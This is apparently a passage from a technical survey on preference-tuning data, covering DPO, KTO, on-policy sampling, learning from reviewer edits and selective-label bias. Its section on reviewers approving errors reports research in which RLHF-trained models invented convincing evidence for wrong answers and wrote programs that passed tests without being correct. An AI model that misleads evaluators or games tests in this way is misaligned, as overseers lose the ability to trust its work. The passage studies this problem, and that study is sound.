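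The two studies agree that making the rejected response worse helps little once it is clearly worse than the chosen one. They disagree about improving the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found little benefit beyond the level of the model being trained, whereas Pan and colleagues found steady gains. The choice of benchmark may explain much of this difference, since Pan and colleagues' gains were largest on AlpacaEval 2 and small on mathematics. But training on Geng and colleagues' weak pairs also produced a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, with over six times as many prompts, so high-quality chosen responses don't seem strictly necessary for that benchmark either.

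It is less certain how far delta learning extends. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for datasets that each contain responses from one pair of models. Averaged over the pairs, the changes in overall benchmark scores ranged from −0.14 to +0.82 percentage points, far below the 6 points in the Tülu 3 experiment.

### When the model's own responses help

Training on on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained, is the most direct way to cover the responses the policy currently produces. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that this was most useful when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When good responses were already likely, supervised training on fixed data could work well. A reward model trained on existing comparisons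 labelled the new responses, so the benefit didn't depend on new human judgements.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why repeated sampling can save data. Each round moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter and reduces the error further. To bring the error down to ε, the number of comparisons grows roughly as

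fixed data from the starting policy: C / ε²

new data from each round's policy: C · log(1/ε)

where C measures how poorly the policy covers the best one. With ε at 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 10,000 and 4.6. The proof assumes exact Bradley–Terry labels, a simple kind of policy that can represent the best one, and batches above a minimum size that itself depends on C. If the starting policy almost never gives a good response, even the first batch may have to be enormous.

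Experiments are consistent with that warning. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either existing UltraFeedback responses or their own responses. The same small ranking model labelled both sets. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training.

| Starting model | Before | Existing responses | Own responses |
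|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama, which its developers had already trained on preferences, gained three times as much from its own responses as from existing ones. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from existing ones. But after a first round on existing responses, a second round on its own raised its score to 33.3, compared with 23.8 after another round on existing data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses at first and high-quality ones later. The differences for Phi-2 are too small to be strong evidence.

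A small share of on-policy data may be enough. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. With high-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With low-quality chosen responses, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7.

### Dataset sizes and returns to more data

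Dataset size alone is a poor predictor of results. The table lists DPO runs by dataset size, with each run's score on AlpacaEval 2 or its average across several benchmarks.

| Data | Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Open Assistant | 4,603 | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 20.9 |
| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 41,633 | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 36.5 |
| Geng and colleagues, model's own responses over a smaller model's | 50,000 | 8 benchmarks | 63.9 | 64.3 |
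| Geng and colleagues, weak Qwen pairs | 271,000 | 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 271,000 | 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.0 |

UltraFeedback has nine times as many prompts as Open Assistant and gave a much larger gain, but the datasets' prompts and responses also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) comes closer to measuring how many comparisons are needed for reasoning tasks. From 16,500 pairs, the researchers selected those whose responses differed most in reasoning quality. Training on the top 1,000 improved the model. Adding more pairs helped less each time, and the top 5,000 worked about as well as the full set, sometimes better. Because these pairs were selected for their large differences in quality, 5,000 random pairs might not work as well.

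More preference pairs can make a model worse at some tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the ideal number of pairs differed between tasks, so its developers tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and kept the combination that scored best on their development tests.

No single minimum applies everywhere, because the number of comparisons needed depends on the model, the data and the goal. A change to a style that the model can already produce takes few comparisons, as in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments. More are needed when good responses are rare, when labels are noisy, or when the responses being compared differ little in quality. Improving an average chat score also takes fewer comparisons than making behaviour reliable on rare requests, since a random sample of prompts will contain few of those requests.

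### Repeat judgements or new pairs

A calculation is possible for a single pair. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and a developer wants to distinguish this from an even split. The usual standard is a two-sided test that wrongly finds a preference 5% of the time when the split is even, and detects the 60–40 preference 80% of the time. The number of independent judgements is about

( (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5) )² = 194

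or roughly 200. A 70–30 preference would take about 47 and a 55–45 preference about 780.

With a budget of 10,000 judgements, the developer could collect 200 on each of 50 such pairs, enough to settle which response raters prefer, or one on each of 10,000 pairs. The second option is usually better for training, which doesn't require a settled answer for any one pair. If raters tend to prefer concise responses, each pair whose responses differ in conciseness adds evidence of that preference, and each new prompt helps show whether it holds in another context.

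Suppose that the share of raters who prefer the concise response averages 60% but varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If N judgements are divided so that each pair gets k of them, the standard error of the estimated average is

√( (0.01 · k + 0.23) / N )

With 1,000 judgements in total, the error is 1.5 points if each pair is judged once, 1.8 points if each is judged ten times, and 4.7 points if each is judged 200 times. Repeating judgements makes the estimate for each pair more precise, but it leaves fewer pairs in the sample to represent the rest.

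Majority votes also use judgements less efficiently than single labels on more pairs. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better response, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time. Under the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues for randomly flipped labels, it takes 25 single labels with a 40% error rate to match one clean label. It takes about 11.4 majority labels, which require about 34 judgements.

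Repeat judgements are worth paying for when another pair would be expensive to obtain, for example when an expert has to write one of the responses. They are also useful in a test set, where a wrong label could change which model appears better, and they are the only way to measure how much raters disagree about a given pair. They don't correct a mistake that most raters share, and 200 judgements from the same person are not independent. A developer who wants to cover many pairs and also measure disagreement can collect one judgement on most pairs and several on a random sample.

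## How can reviewers' decisions be turned into training data?

Reviewers check a model's output as part of their work. They approve a draft, edit it, reject it, choose between alternatives or write a comment. Collecting their decisions takes little extra work, but reviewers are trying to finish a task, not label data, so each kind of decision leaves out some information. Developers can turn the decisions into preference pairs, examples for supervised fine-tuning, verdicts on single responses, or a penalty based on how much the reviewer changed.

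### What each decision shows

When a reviewer picks one of two drafts, developers get a preference pair. It shows which draft the reviewer preferred, but not whether either was good enough to use. If the reviewer then edits the chosen draft, developers have a ranking of three responses, with the edited version first, the chosen draft second and the other draft last.

An edit shows that the reviewer thought the changes were worth the effort. The edited version becomes the chosen response in a pair, and the draft the rejected one. The edited version may still be far from ideal, because the reviewer may have fixed only the worst problem. Text the reviewer left unchanged may be good, tolerable or unread.

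A rejection without a replacement shows only that the reviewer didn't want to use the output. It doesn't identify the fault or a better response. There may not even be a fault, as when a reviewer rejects a well-written reply because a colleague has already phoned the customer.

An approval shows that the output met the reviewer's standard, which may be low for an internal note and high for a letter to a regulator. The model might have given a much better response that the reviewer never saw. A quick approval can also mean that the reviewer hardly read the output.

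A written comment can explain a reviewer's decision, but none of the losses described so far takes a comment as input. If a reviewer writes that a deadline is wrong, a person or another model can correct it. Once the reviewer has approved the corrected draft, developers can pair it with the original. Comments also help developers sort rejections, for example by separating bad drafts from requests that should never have reached the model.

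### A thousand reviewed outputs

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 outputs, each for a different prompt. They approve 700, edit 180 and reject 120 without a replacement. The table shows which of these decisions can be used in each form of training data.

| Form of data | Approved (700) | Edited (180) | Rejected (120) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | – | 180 pairs | – | 180 |
| Supervised examples | 700 outputs | 180 edited versions | – | 880 |
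| Verdicts on the model's outputs | 700 good | 180 bad | 120 bad | 1,000 |
| The same, plus edited versions | 700 good | 180 bad, 180 good | 120 bad | 1,180 |
| Edit costs | 700 of zero | 180 above zero | – | 880 |

DPO can directly use only the 180 edited outputs, because an approved output has no alternative to compare it with. Pairing an approved output with itself would teach the model nothing, since the two terms in the loss would cancel.

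Labeling every edited draft as a bad response makes all 1,000 outputs usable, but it treats a draft with one wrong word the same as one the reviewer discarded. Adding the edited versions as good responses partly corrects this. Training then lowers the probability of the shared wording in the draft and raises it in the edited version, so most of the net effect is on the words that changed. The two effects on the shared wording don't cancel completely, just as they don't for near-identical pairs in DPO.

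### Learning from verdicts without pairs

An unpaired verdict marks a single response as good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a direct method for such data, called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

For each response, let ℓ be the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The loss, in the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, is

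good response: loss = λ_D · ( 1 − σ( β · (ℓ − z) ) )

bad response: loss = λ_U · σ( β · (ℓ − z) )

λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable responses. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Sampling new responses to measure this divergence would be slow, so the software pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as z for every response in the batch.

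At the start of training, ℓ and z are both zero and, with both weights at 1, every response has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and z has risen to 5. A good response that has gained 5 in log-probability still has a loss of 0.5, because it has gained no more than unrelated text. A good response that has gained 15 has a loss of 0.27. The reference point therefore stops the policy from lowering its loss by raising the probability of everything that resembles the training data. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on the same good responses, z soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing it at zero to save computation.

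In KTO, each response's influence on training is proportional to σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), where u is β · (ℓ − z). This weight peaks at 0.25 when u is zero and falls as u moves in either direction. A good response with u at −5 gets a weight of 0.007, whereas DPO would give a weight of 0.993 to a pair that the policy ranked wrongly by the same amount. The examples that the policy gets most wrong therefore have little effect on KTO training. This helps when their labels are wrong but hurts when the labels are correct and the examples are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit complex data for this reason, and they recommend reducing the risk with a lower β and more training passes.

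### Setting the weights

When good and bad responses are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

(λ_D · number of good responses) / (λ_U · number of bad responses) is between 1 and 1.5

This range comes from experiments. With 700 good responses, 300 bad ones and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 1.56 and 2.33. If developers add the 180 edited versions as good responses, the range becomes 1.96 to 2.93. Developers can set λ_U higher when avoiding bad responses matters more than producing excellent ones, as in preventing toxic output.

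The weights also decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose a share a of reviewers would approve a particular response. With z fixed, its average loss is

λ_D · a · (1 − σ(u)) + λ_U · (1 − a) · σ(u)

This is a straight line in σ(u), so it has no minimum in between. Training pushes the response up without limit if a exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U) and down without limit if a is lower. The threshold is 50% with equal weights, and 61% to 70% across the recommended range for the 700 and 300. A response that 65% of reviewers would approve could therefore rise or fall depending on a setting that the developers chose for a different reason. In practice, the movement slows as each response's influence shrinks. With DPO, by contrast, disagreement between raters produces a finite target.

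Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. They prove that if the reference policy strongly favoured the minority's favourite response, DPO's best policy can still give that response more often than the majority's, while a KTO update makes the majority's favourite relatively more likely. But this compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a single KTO update, and a DPO update on the same labels would also favour the majority's response.

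### What KTO assumes

KTO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, but it makes other assumptions. For each prompt, it treats good responses as samples from one desirable distribution and bad responses as samples from an undesirable one. It also assumes that people judge a response against the range of other responses the model might give. The shape of the loss comes from experiments on monetary gambles, though a logistic curve replaces the original formula because that formula was numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently.

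The need for a common standard is probably a bigger problem with reviewers. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, including the difficulty of the task and the reviewer's strictness that day. These effects remain in unpaired verdicts because KTO uses the same z for the whole batch. If reviewers approve nearly every meeting reminder and reject most replies to complaints, KTO will make adequate replies to complaints less likely along with the bad ones.

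The published results are encouraging but don't test this. Ethayarajh and colleagues took a Mistral model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it on UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with DPO and to 53.5% with KTO. When they used only one response from each pair, KTO reached 50.0%. With Llama 7B, KTO still did better than DPO after they discarded 90% of the chosen responses and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33.

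In another test, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. KTO with one response per prompt used 72% less data than DPO. Its responses beat the dataset's own 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, but the margins of error were about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The verdicts in all these experiments came from preference data, with preferred responses relabelled as good and the rest as bad. None of the experiments used approvals that people had given to single responses.

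Developers who switch from DPO to KTO also need to retune their training settings. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times higher than for DPO. They recommend KTO for data that naturally come as good-or-bad verdicts, but think DPO will do better on preference pairs with few errors or contradictions.

### Finding a partner for a rejected output

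A developer could use the 120 rejected outputs with DPO by generating a new response to each prompt and labeling it as chosen. This gives 120 more pairs, but nobody has judged the new responses, and the model has already failed on these prompts.

Suppose reviewers would also reject half of the new responses. In those pairs, the new response is as likely to be worse than the original as better, so about 25% of all the labels are wrong. By the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues for randomly flipped labels, the 120 pairs are then equivalent to about 30 correctly labeled ones. The true number may be lower, because the errors aren't random. If the reviewer rejected a reply because nobody should have replied at all, every new reply is wrong for the same reason.

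Using a stronger model to write the new responses makes them better on average, but every chosen response then comes from one model and every rejected response from another. Training can therefore widen the gap between them by copying the stronger model's length, layout and common phrases. Geng and colleagues also labelled pairs by their source and still got good results. However, they had reason to expect a general difference in quality, whereas a reviewer rejects a response for a particular fault, which the new response may repeat.

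The safest remedy is to ask the reviewer to judge the new response, which takes about as much work as reviewing any other output. A program can check the response instead if the answer is verifiable. Otherwise, developers can leave the rejections as unpaired verdicts.

### Three ways to use an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from a prompt, the model's draft and the user's edited version.

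Developers can use the edited version as an example for supervised fine-tuning. This is simple and also works for approvals, which Misra and colleagues treat as empty edits. But it teaches the model to improve the text only as far as the user did, and it doesn't use the draft.

They can also treat the edit as a preference and train with DPO. Even if the user improved the draft only a little, the pair shows the direction of improvement, and the policy can in principle move further in that direction than the user did.

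Developers can also train a model to reduce the amount of editing its drafts need. Misra and colleagues measure editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Developers train another model to predict this distance from the prompt and the draft, then use it as RLHF uses a reward model, except that lower is better. An approval gives a distance of zero, but a rejection without a replacement gives no distance. Distance is also a rough measure of harm, because correcting the dose in a medical letter may change one token, while rewriting a greeting may change ten.

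### When an edit counts as a comparison

DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but a user who edits a draft isn't choosing between two finished responses. Misra and colleagues give a condition under which the formula still applies. Write q(B | A) for the probability that a user who receives draft A turns it into B. Their balance equation requires, for any two responses to a prompt,

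q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π*(B) / π*(A)

where π* is the best policy, the one with the lowest expected edit cost plus KL penalty.

Suppose the best policy gives A 20% of the time and B 60%. Users must then be three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A, for example 30% and 10% of the time. If the reference policy writes A in 600 cases out of 1,000 and B in 300, users make 180 edits from A to B and 30 from B to A, a ratio of six to one. The best policy doubles B's probability, from 0.3 to 0.6, and cuts A's to a third, from 0.6 to 0.2, so B's probability relative to A's also rises by a factor of six. The ratio of edits therefore measures exactly how far the best policy departs from the reference policy.

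In general, a pair of A and B can arise because the model wrote A and the user changed it to B, or the reverse. The probability that the pair favours B is

π_ref(A) · q(B | A) / ( π_ref(A) · q(B | A) + π_ref(B) · q(A | B) )

Substituting the balance equation and the formula for the best policy gives

P(B preferred to A) = σ( ( c(A) − c(B) ) / β )

where c is the expected edit cost of a response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus c/β as the score.

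The paper's derivation omits the division by β in its last step. The edits still fit a Bradley–Terry model, but the omission affects which β developers should use in DPO. Because the edits already reflect the full change from the reference policy to the best one, DPO recovers the best policy only if the β in its own loss is 1. If β were 0.1, DPO would move the log-ratios ten times too far.

### What the balance equation asks of an editor

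The equation still holds if editors are reluctant to make large changes, as long as they are equally reluctant in both directions, because the reluctance then cancels from the ratio. But the effort is often unequal, since deleting an unnecessary paragraph takes seconds while writing a missing one may take ten minutes. If reviewers cut readily and seldom add, the data will exaggerate their preference for short responses.

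The equation also requires edits in both directions. If A contains a misspelling that B corrects, q(A | B) can be practically zero, because reviewers don't introduce misspellings. Under the equation, the best policy then never produces A, and the DPO loss has no finite optimum, as with unanimous raters. All reviewers must also apply the same standard to a given prompt, whichever draft they receive.

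Misra and colleagues also assume that, from any draft, the user has at least probability γ of producing the best response. This assumption matters mainly for supervised fine-tuning. They prove that editing then shrinks the distance between the distribution of responses and the best policy to at most 1 − γ of what it was. At most 20% of the distance remains if γ is 0.8, but up to 90% may remain if γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edited responses will be as far from the best policy as they are. Their guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on γ, but it requires the balance equation and good coverage.

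### An experiment with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested these ideas on summarising articles and writing emails. The articles came from four domains, each with a hidden list of preferences, such as a structured layout with a professional greeting and closing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts without being given the list or the domain. Qwen 3 32B simulated the user and edited each draft to fit the list.

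The researchers collected 20,000 summary examples and 10,000 email examples from each of two kinds of simulated user. Thorough editors applied every preference on the list, while partial editors applied a random selection each time. The researchers then tested each trained model on 200 new requests, always with a thorough editor. The table shows the average edit cost, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. Each figure is the average of three runs.

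| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the cost of summaries when trained on edits from thorough editors, but had almost no effect when trained on edits from partial ones. This is consistent with the theory, since partial edits leave responses far from the best policy. On emails, DPO reached the same cost with either kind of editor, which is also consistent with the theory. But on summaries, DPO trained on thorough edits did worse than no training.

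Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, one of the remedies for likelihood displacement, produced the summaries that needed by far the least editing. For emails, however, the combined method only matched DPO with thorough editors and barely improved on the untrained model with partial ones. Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor weight for the supervised term. They had selected settings by the probability each model assigned to 200 held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing the model's own drafts will need.

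The last row of the table shows a strategy meant to avoid choosing a method in advance. The software keeps all three trained models and tries each on incoming requests. Over time it sends more requests to the model whose drafts have needed the least editing, while still testing the others occasionally. This never gave the lowest cost, because some requests went to the weaker models, but it improved on the untrained model in every setting.

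Models trained with DPO or the combined method tended to repeat text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens, despite a search over settings. The researchers cut off a response once it began to repeat 200 consecutive characters, and did the same for every method to keep the comparison fair. The costs for both methods, including DPO's 1.08, were measured after this cutoff was applied. A team that used either method would need a similar filter or a more stable loss.

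The main pattern held when Llama 3.3 70B acted as the editor during testing. The combined method's costs for summaries were 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.97 and 0.78 for DPO. But both editors were language models following the same written lists of preferences, so the experiment didn't test the effects of human reviewers getting tired, changing their minds or approving bad drafts to save time. The experiment also used far more data than many teams have. At the rate of 180 edits per 1,000 outputs, a team would have to review about 56,000 outputs to collect 10,000 edits.

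### Corrected translations

Translators routinely correct machine translations before publication, and publishers usually keep only the corrected version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses the original and corrected versions as preference pairs.

The researchers had reason to prefer edits to ordinary comparisons, because a translator who corrects a text is trying to improve it, which makes the direction of the preference clear. In an earlier study by Kreutzer and colleagues, raters agreed less when they compared two translations than when they scored translations out of five, perhaps because one translation can be more fluent and the other more faithful.

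The English–German data consisted of 7,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a machine translation and a corrected version. The English–Russian data had 9,290 sentences from the localisation of Microsoft Office, translated by Microsoft's production system. Translators left only 6.4% of the German translations unchanged, but 56.7% of the Russian ones. Because only changed translations gave usable pairs, the Russian data yielded just over 4,000, while supervised fine-tuning could use all 9,290 sentences.

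Berger and colleagues trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, with supervised fine-tuning, with IPO and with a sum of the two losses. They chose IPO because each pair has a label in only one direction, which gives DPO no finite target. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XL, a model that rates translations without needing a human reference translation.

| Translation or training | German | Russian |
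|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Translators' corrected versions | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Tower-Base, no further training | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Supervised | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| IPO | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| Supervised, then IPO | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Supervised, then IPO plus supervised term | 95.9 | 95.9 |

The untrained model often translated its own instructions into Russian and ignored the source sentence. IPO alone couldn't fix this, because it only changes how likely one version of a translation is relative to another. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the task, and preference training then improved its translations slightly. The researchers also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the results. MetricX, a separate automatic measure, showed the same overall pattern, but no people judged the translations.

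Supervised training on the corrected versions also made the original machine translations more likely, although the model had not been trained on them, because the two versions share most of their words. On the Russian data, it raised the probability of the uncorrected versions more than that of the corrected ones. Preference training counteracted this effect. In the German test data, the corrected version was more probable per token in 58% of pairs before training, 62% after supervised training and 70% after supervised training followed by IPO.

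### Training only on the words that changed

When two versions share most of their text, developers can restrict the loss to the part that differs. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* for instructions about how a model should reason, such as reasoning in Chinese. An automatic editor finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces a few tokens there. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor makes further corrections if necessary. Training then raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, which average fewer than two per correction, while a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for the text in between close to those of the original model.

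The researchers tested Qwen3-32B on ReasonIF, a benchmark for such instructions. The model complied 13% of the time before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the whole corrected texts raised this to 40%, and training on only the corrected tokens in the same texts raised it to 87%. Repeating the process with new responses from the current model raised it to 97%. However, compliance with kinds of instruction absent from training was 34% with this method, compared with 68% with the fixed dataset.

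The results are also relevant to using a stronger model to write replacements. Fine-tuning on complete reasoning from a GPT model raised compliance to 92%, but accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 43%. With the small corrections, accuracy fell only to 57–59%.

This method would need some adaptation to use reviewers' edits. It corrects the earliest mistake and lets the model write what follows, whereas a reviewer edits a finished draft and keeps the rest. The instructions in the experiment were also easy to check. Yakovleva and colleagues describe how to use the same corrections as DPO pairs, but leave comparing the two approaches to future work.

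### Systems that learn from users' acceptances

The clearest deployed example is Cursor's code editor, whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The company says that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that it trains the model on acceptances and rejections with reinforcement learning. It releases new versions several times a day and trains on users' responses to them, so the data always concerns recent output. This lets the company use each decision as a reward without finding a second response to pair with the first.

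Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). By Cursor's own figures, it makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement in acceptance rate would then have come from withholding suggestions that users would have ignored. That is useful in an editor, where a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, but it is weak evidence that acceptances can teach a model to write better code.

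Programmers accept suggestions deliberately in such a system, but it may also record rejections they didn't intend. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's method built on Continue, a coding assistant. The software records a rejection when the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads the suggestion for longer than that, answers the phone or types the same code by hand is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

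## When do reviewers' decisions mislead the training?

A correction dataset can mislead training even if developers convert every decision into training data sensibly. Reviewers check only some outputs and miss some of the errors in those. Their edits may correct a model that the developers have since replaced, or follow a rule that has since changed. Changing the loss function fixes few of these problems, so developers need to know how each decision came about.

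### Outputs that nobody reviewed

Suppose a company's software writes 10,000 replies in a month and flags 1,000 of them as risky. Reviewers check every flagged reply and 450 (5%) of the other 9,000. They find fault with 400 of the flagged replies and 27 of the 450 unflagged ones.

Among the 1,450 reviewed replies, 29% were faulty. But each of the 450 unflagged ones stands for 20 replies, so the estimate for the whole month is

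(400 + 20 · 27) / 10,000 = 9.4%

Flagged replies make up only 10% of the model's replies but 69% of the reviewers' decisions, so training on the unweighted decisions would overrepresent them. Developers can correct this by weighting the loss on each decision by the inverse of the reply's probability of review, which gives a weight of 1 to flagged replies and 20 to the rest. The balance matters for DPO whenever the policy can't fit every pair. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, the number of comparisons of each kind determined which errors DPO made.

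Weighting makes the results less precise, because one careless edit to an unflagged reply now counts 20 times. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted decisions is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(1,000 · 1 + 450 · 20)² / (1,000 · 1² + 450 · 20²) = 552

Developers may therefore choose smaller weights for training, especially if mistakes in flagged replies do more harm. But they need the full weights to measure how often the model makes mistakes.

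The calculation works only if the software draws the 5% at random and records the sampling rate. Suppose reviewers instead open 450 unflagged replies that look odd to them and find 90 faulty. Weighting each of these replies by 20 then gives an estimated fault rate of 22%, more than twice the true rate.

Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a human decision determines which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lending company whose records showed whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. The loan officers may also have relied on impressions they didn't record, so rejected applicants could differ from approved ones in ways missing from the data.

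Weighting can't help with cases that have no chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline where the outcome was known only for calls that staff investigated. They proposed treating the staff's decision as the right answer for the kinds of calls that staff almost never investigated. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on known outcomes did badly on those calls, and testing it only on known outcomes didn't reveal the failure. In the real data their method made little difference, probably because few calls were of a kind that staff almost always dismissed.

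That remedy assumes an expert looked at each case and dismissed it for good reason. If a company sends some kinds of reply without review, developers shouldn't count those replies as approved. If a tenth of all replies go unreviewed, the overall share of faulty replies could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only ranges when the person selecting cases sees unrecorded information. Its exact estimates require that selection depend only on recorded facts and that every kind of case have some chance of selection.

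Differences between reviewers can partly make up for missing labels. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), one decision-maker might have labeled a case that another left unlabeled. To use these differences, developers must record who handled each case, and it helps if the software assigns cases at random.

### Errors that reviewers approve

An approval shows that the reviewer noticed nothing worth fixing in the time available. If the output contains an unnoticed error, supervised fine-tuning and KTO teach the model to repeat it. An error that the reviewer misses while editing does less harm under DPO because it appears in both the chosen and the rejected response, so its effects largely cancel.

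People can miss a large share of errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had one model answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program, and paid a bonus for correct judgements. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

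The researchers tried two reward models for the answers, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and a general one trained on votes from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests that the students tended to write. The last column of the results table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

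| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the first model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the students' tests without being correct.

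In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the reported effect of RLHF. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

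This criticism applies less to the figures from before RLHF, since the reported bugs affect the RLHF stage. In those figures, people approved 30% of the wrong programs and 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. The rate for answers is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so three minutes was probably too short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. This is only indirect evidence that people defer to automated output, because they didn't judge the same work under a person's name.

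Undetected errors also make the approval rate a poor measure of progress. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are wrong, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct programs and 29.6% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 78%, and 7.6% of approved programs are wrong. If a later model is equally accurate but reviewers approve 47.9% of its wrong programs, the approval rate rises to 82%, and 11.7% of approved programs are wrong.

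People may also accept a choice they didn't make as their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91% of those cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the result is little evidence of how carefully people had compared them. But it does mean that a reason given after a decision only weakly confirms that decision.

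Some errors become visible only later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3 8B to advise shoppers. A language model played the shopper and supplied the preferences. For one version, it judged the advice immediately, and for the other, it first learned some of the consequences of the purchase. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people, who rated the advice out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

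| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

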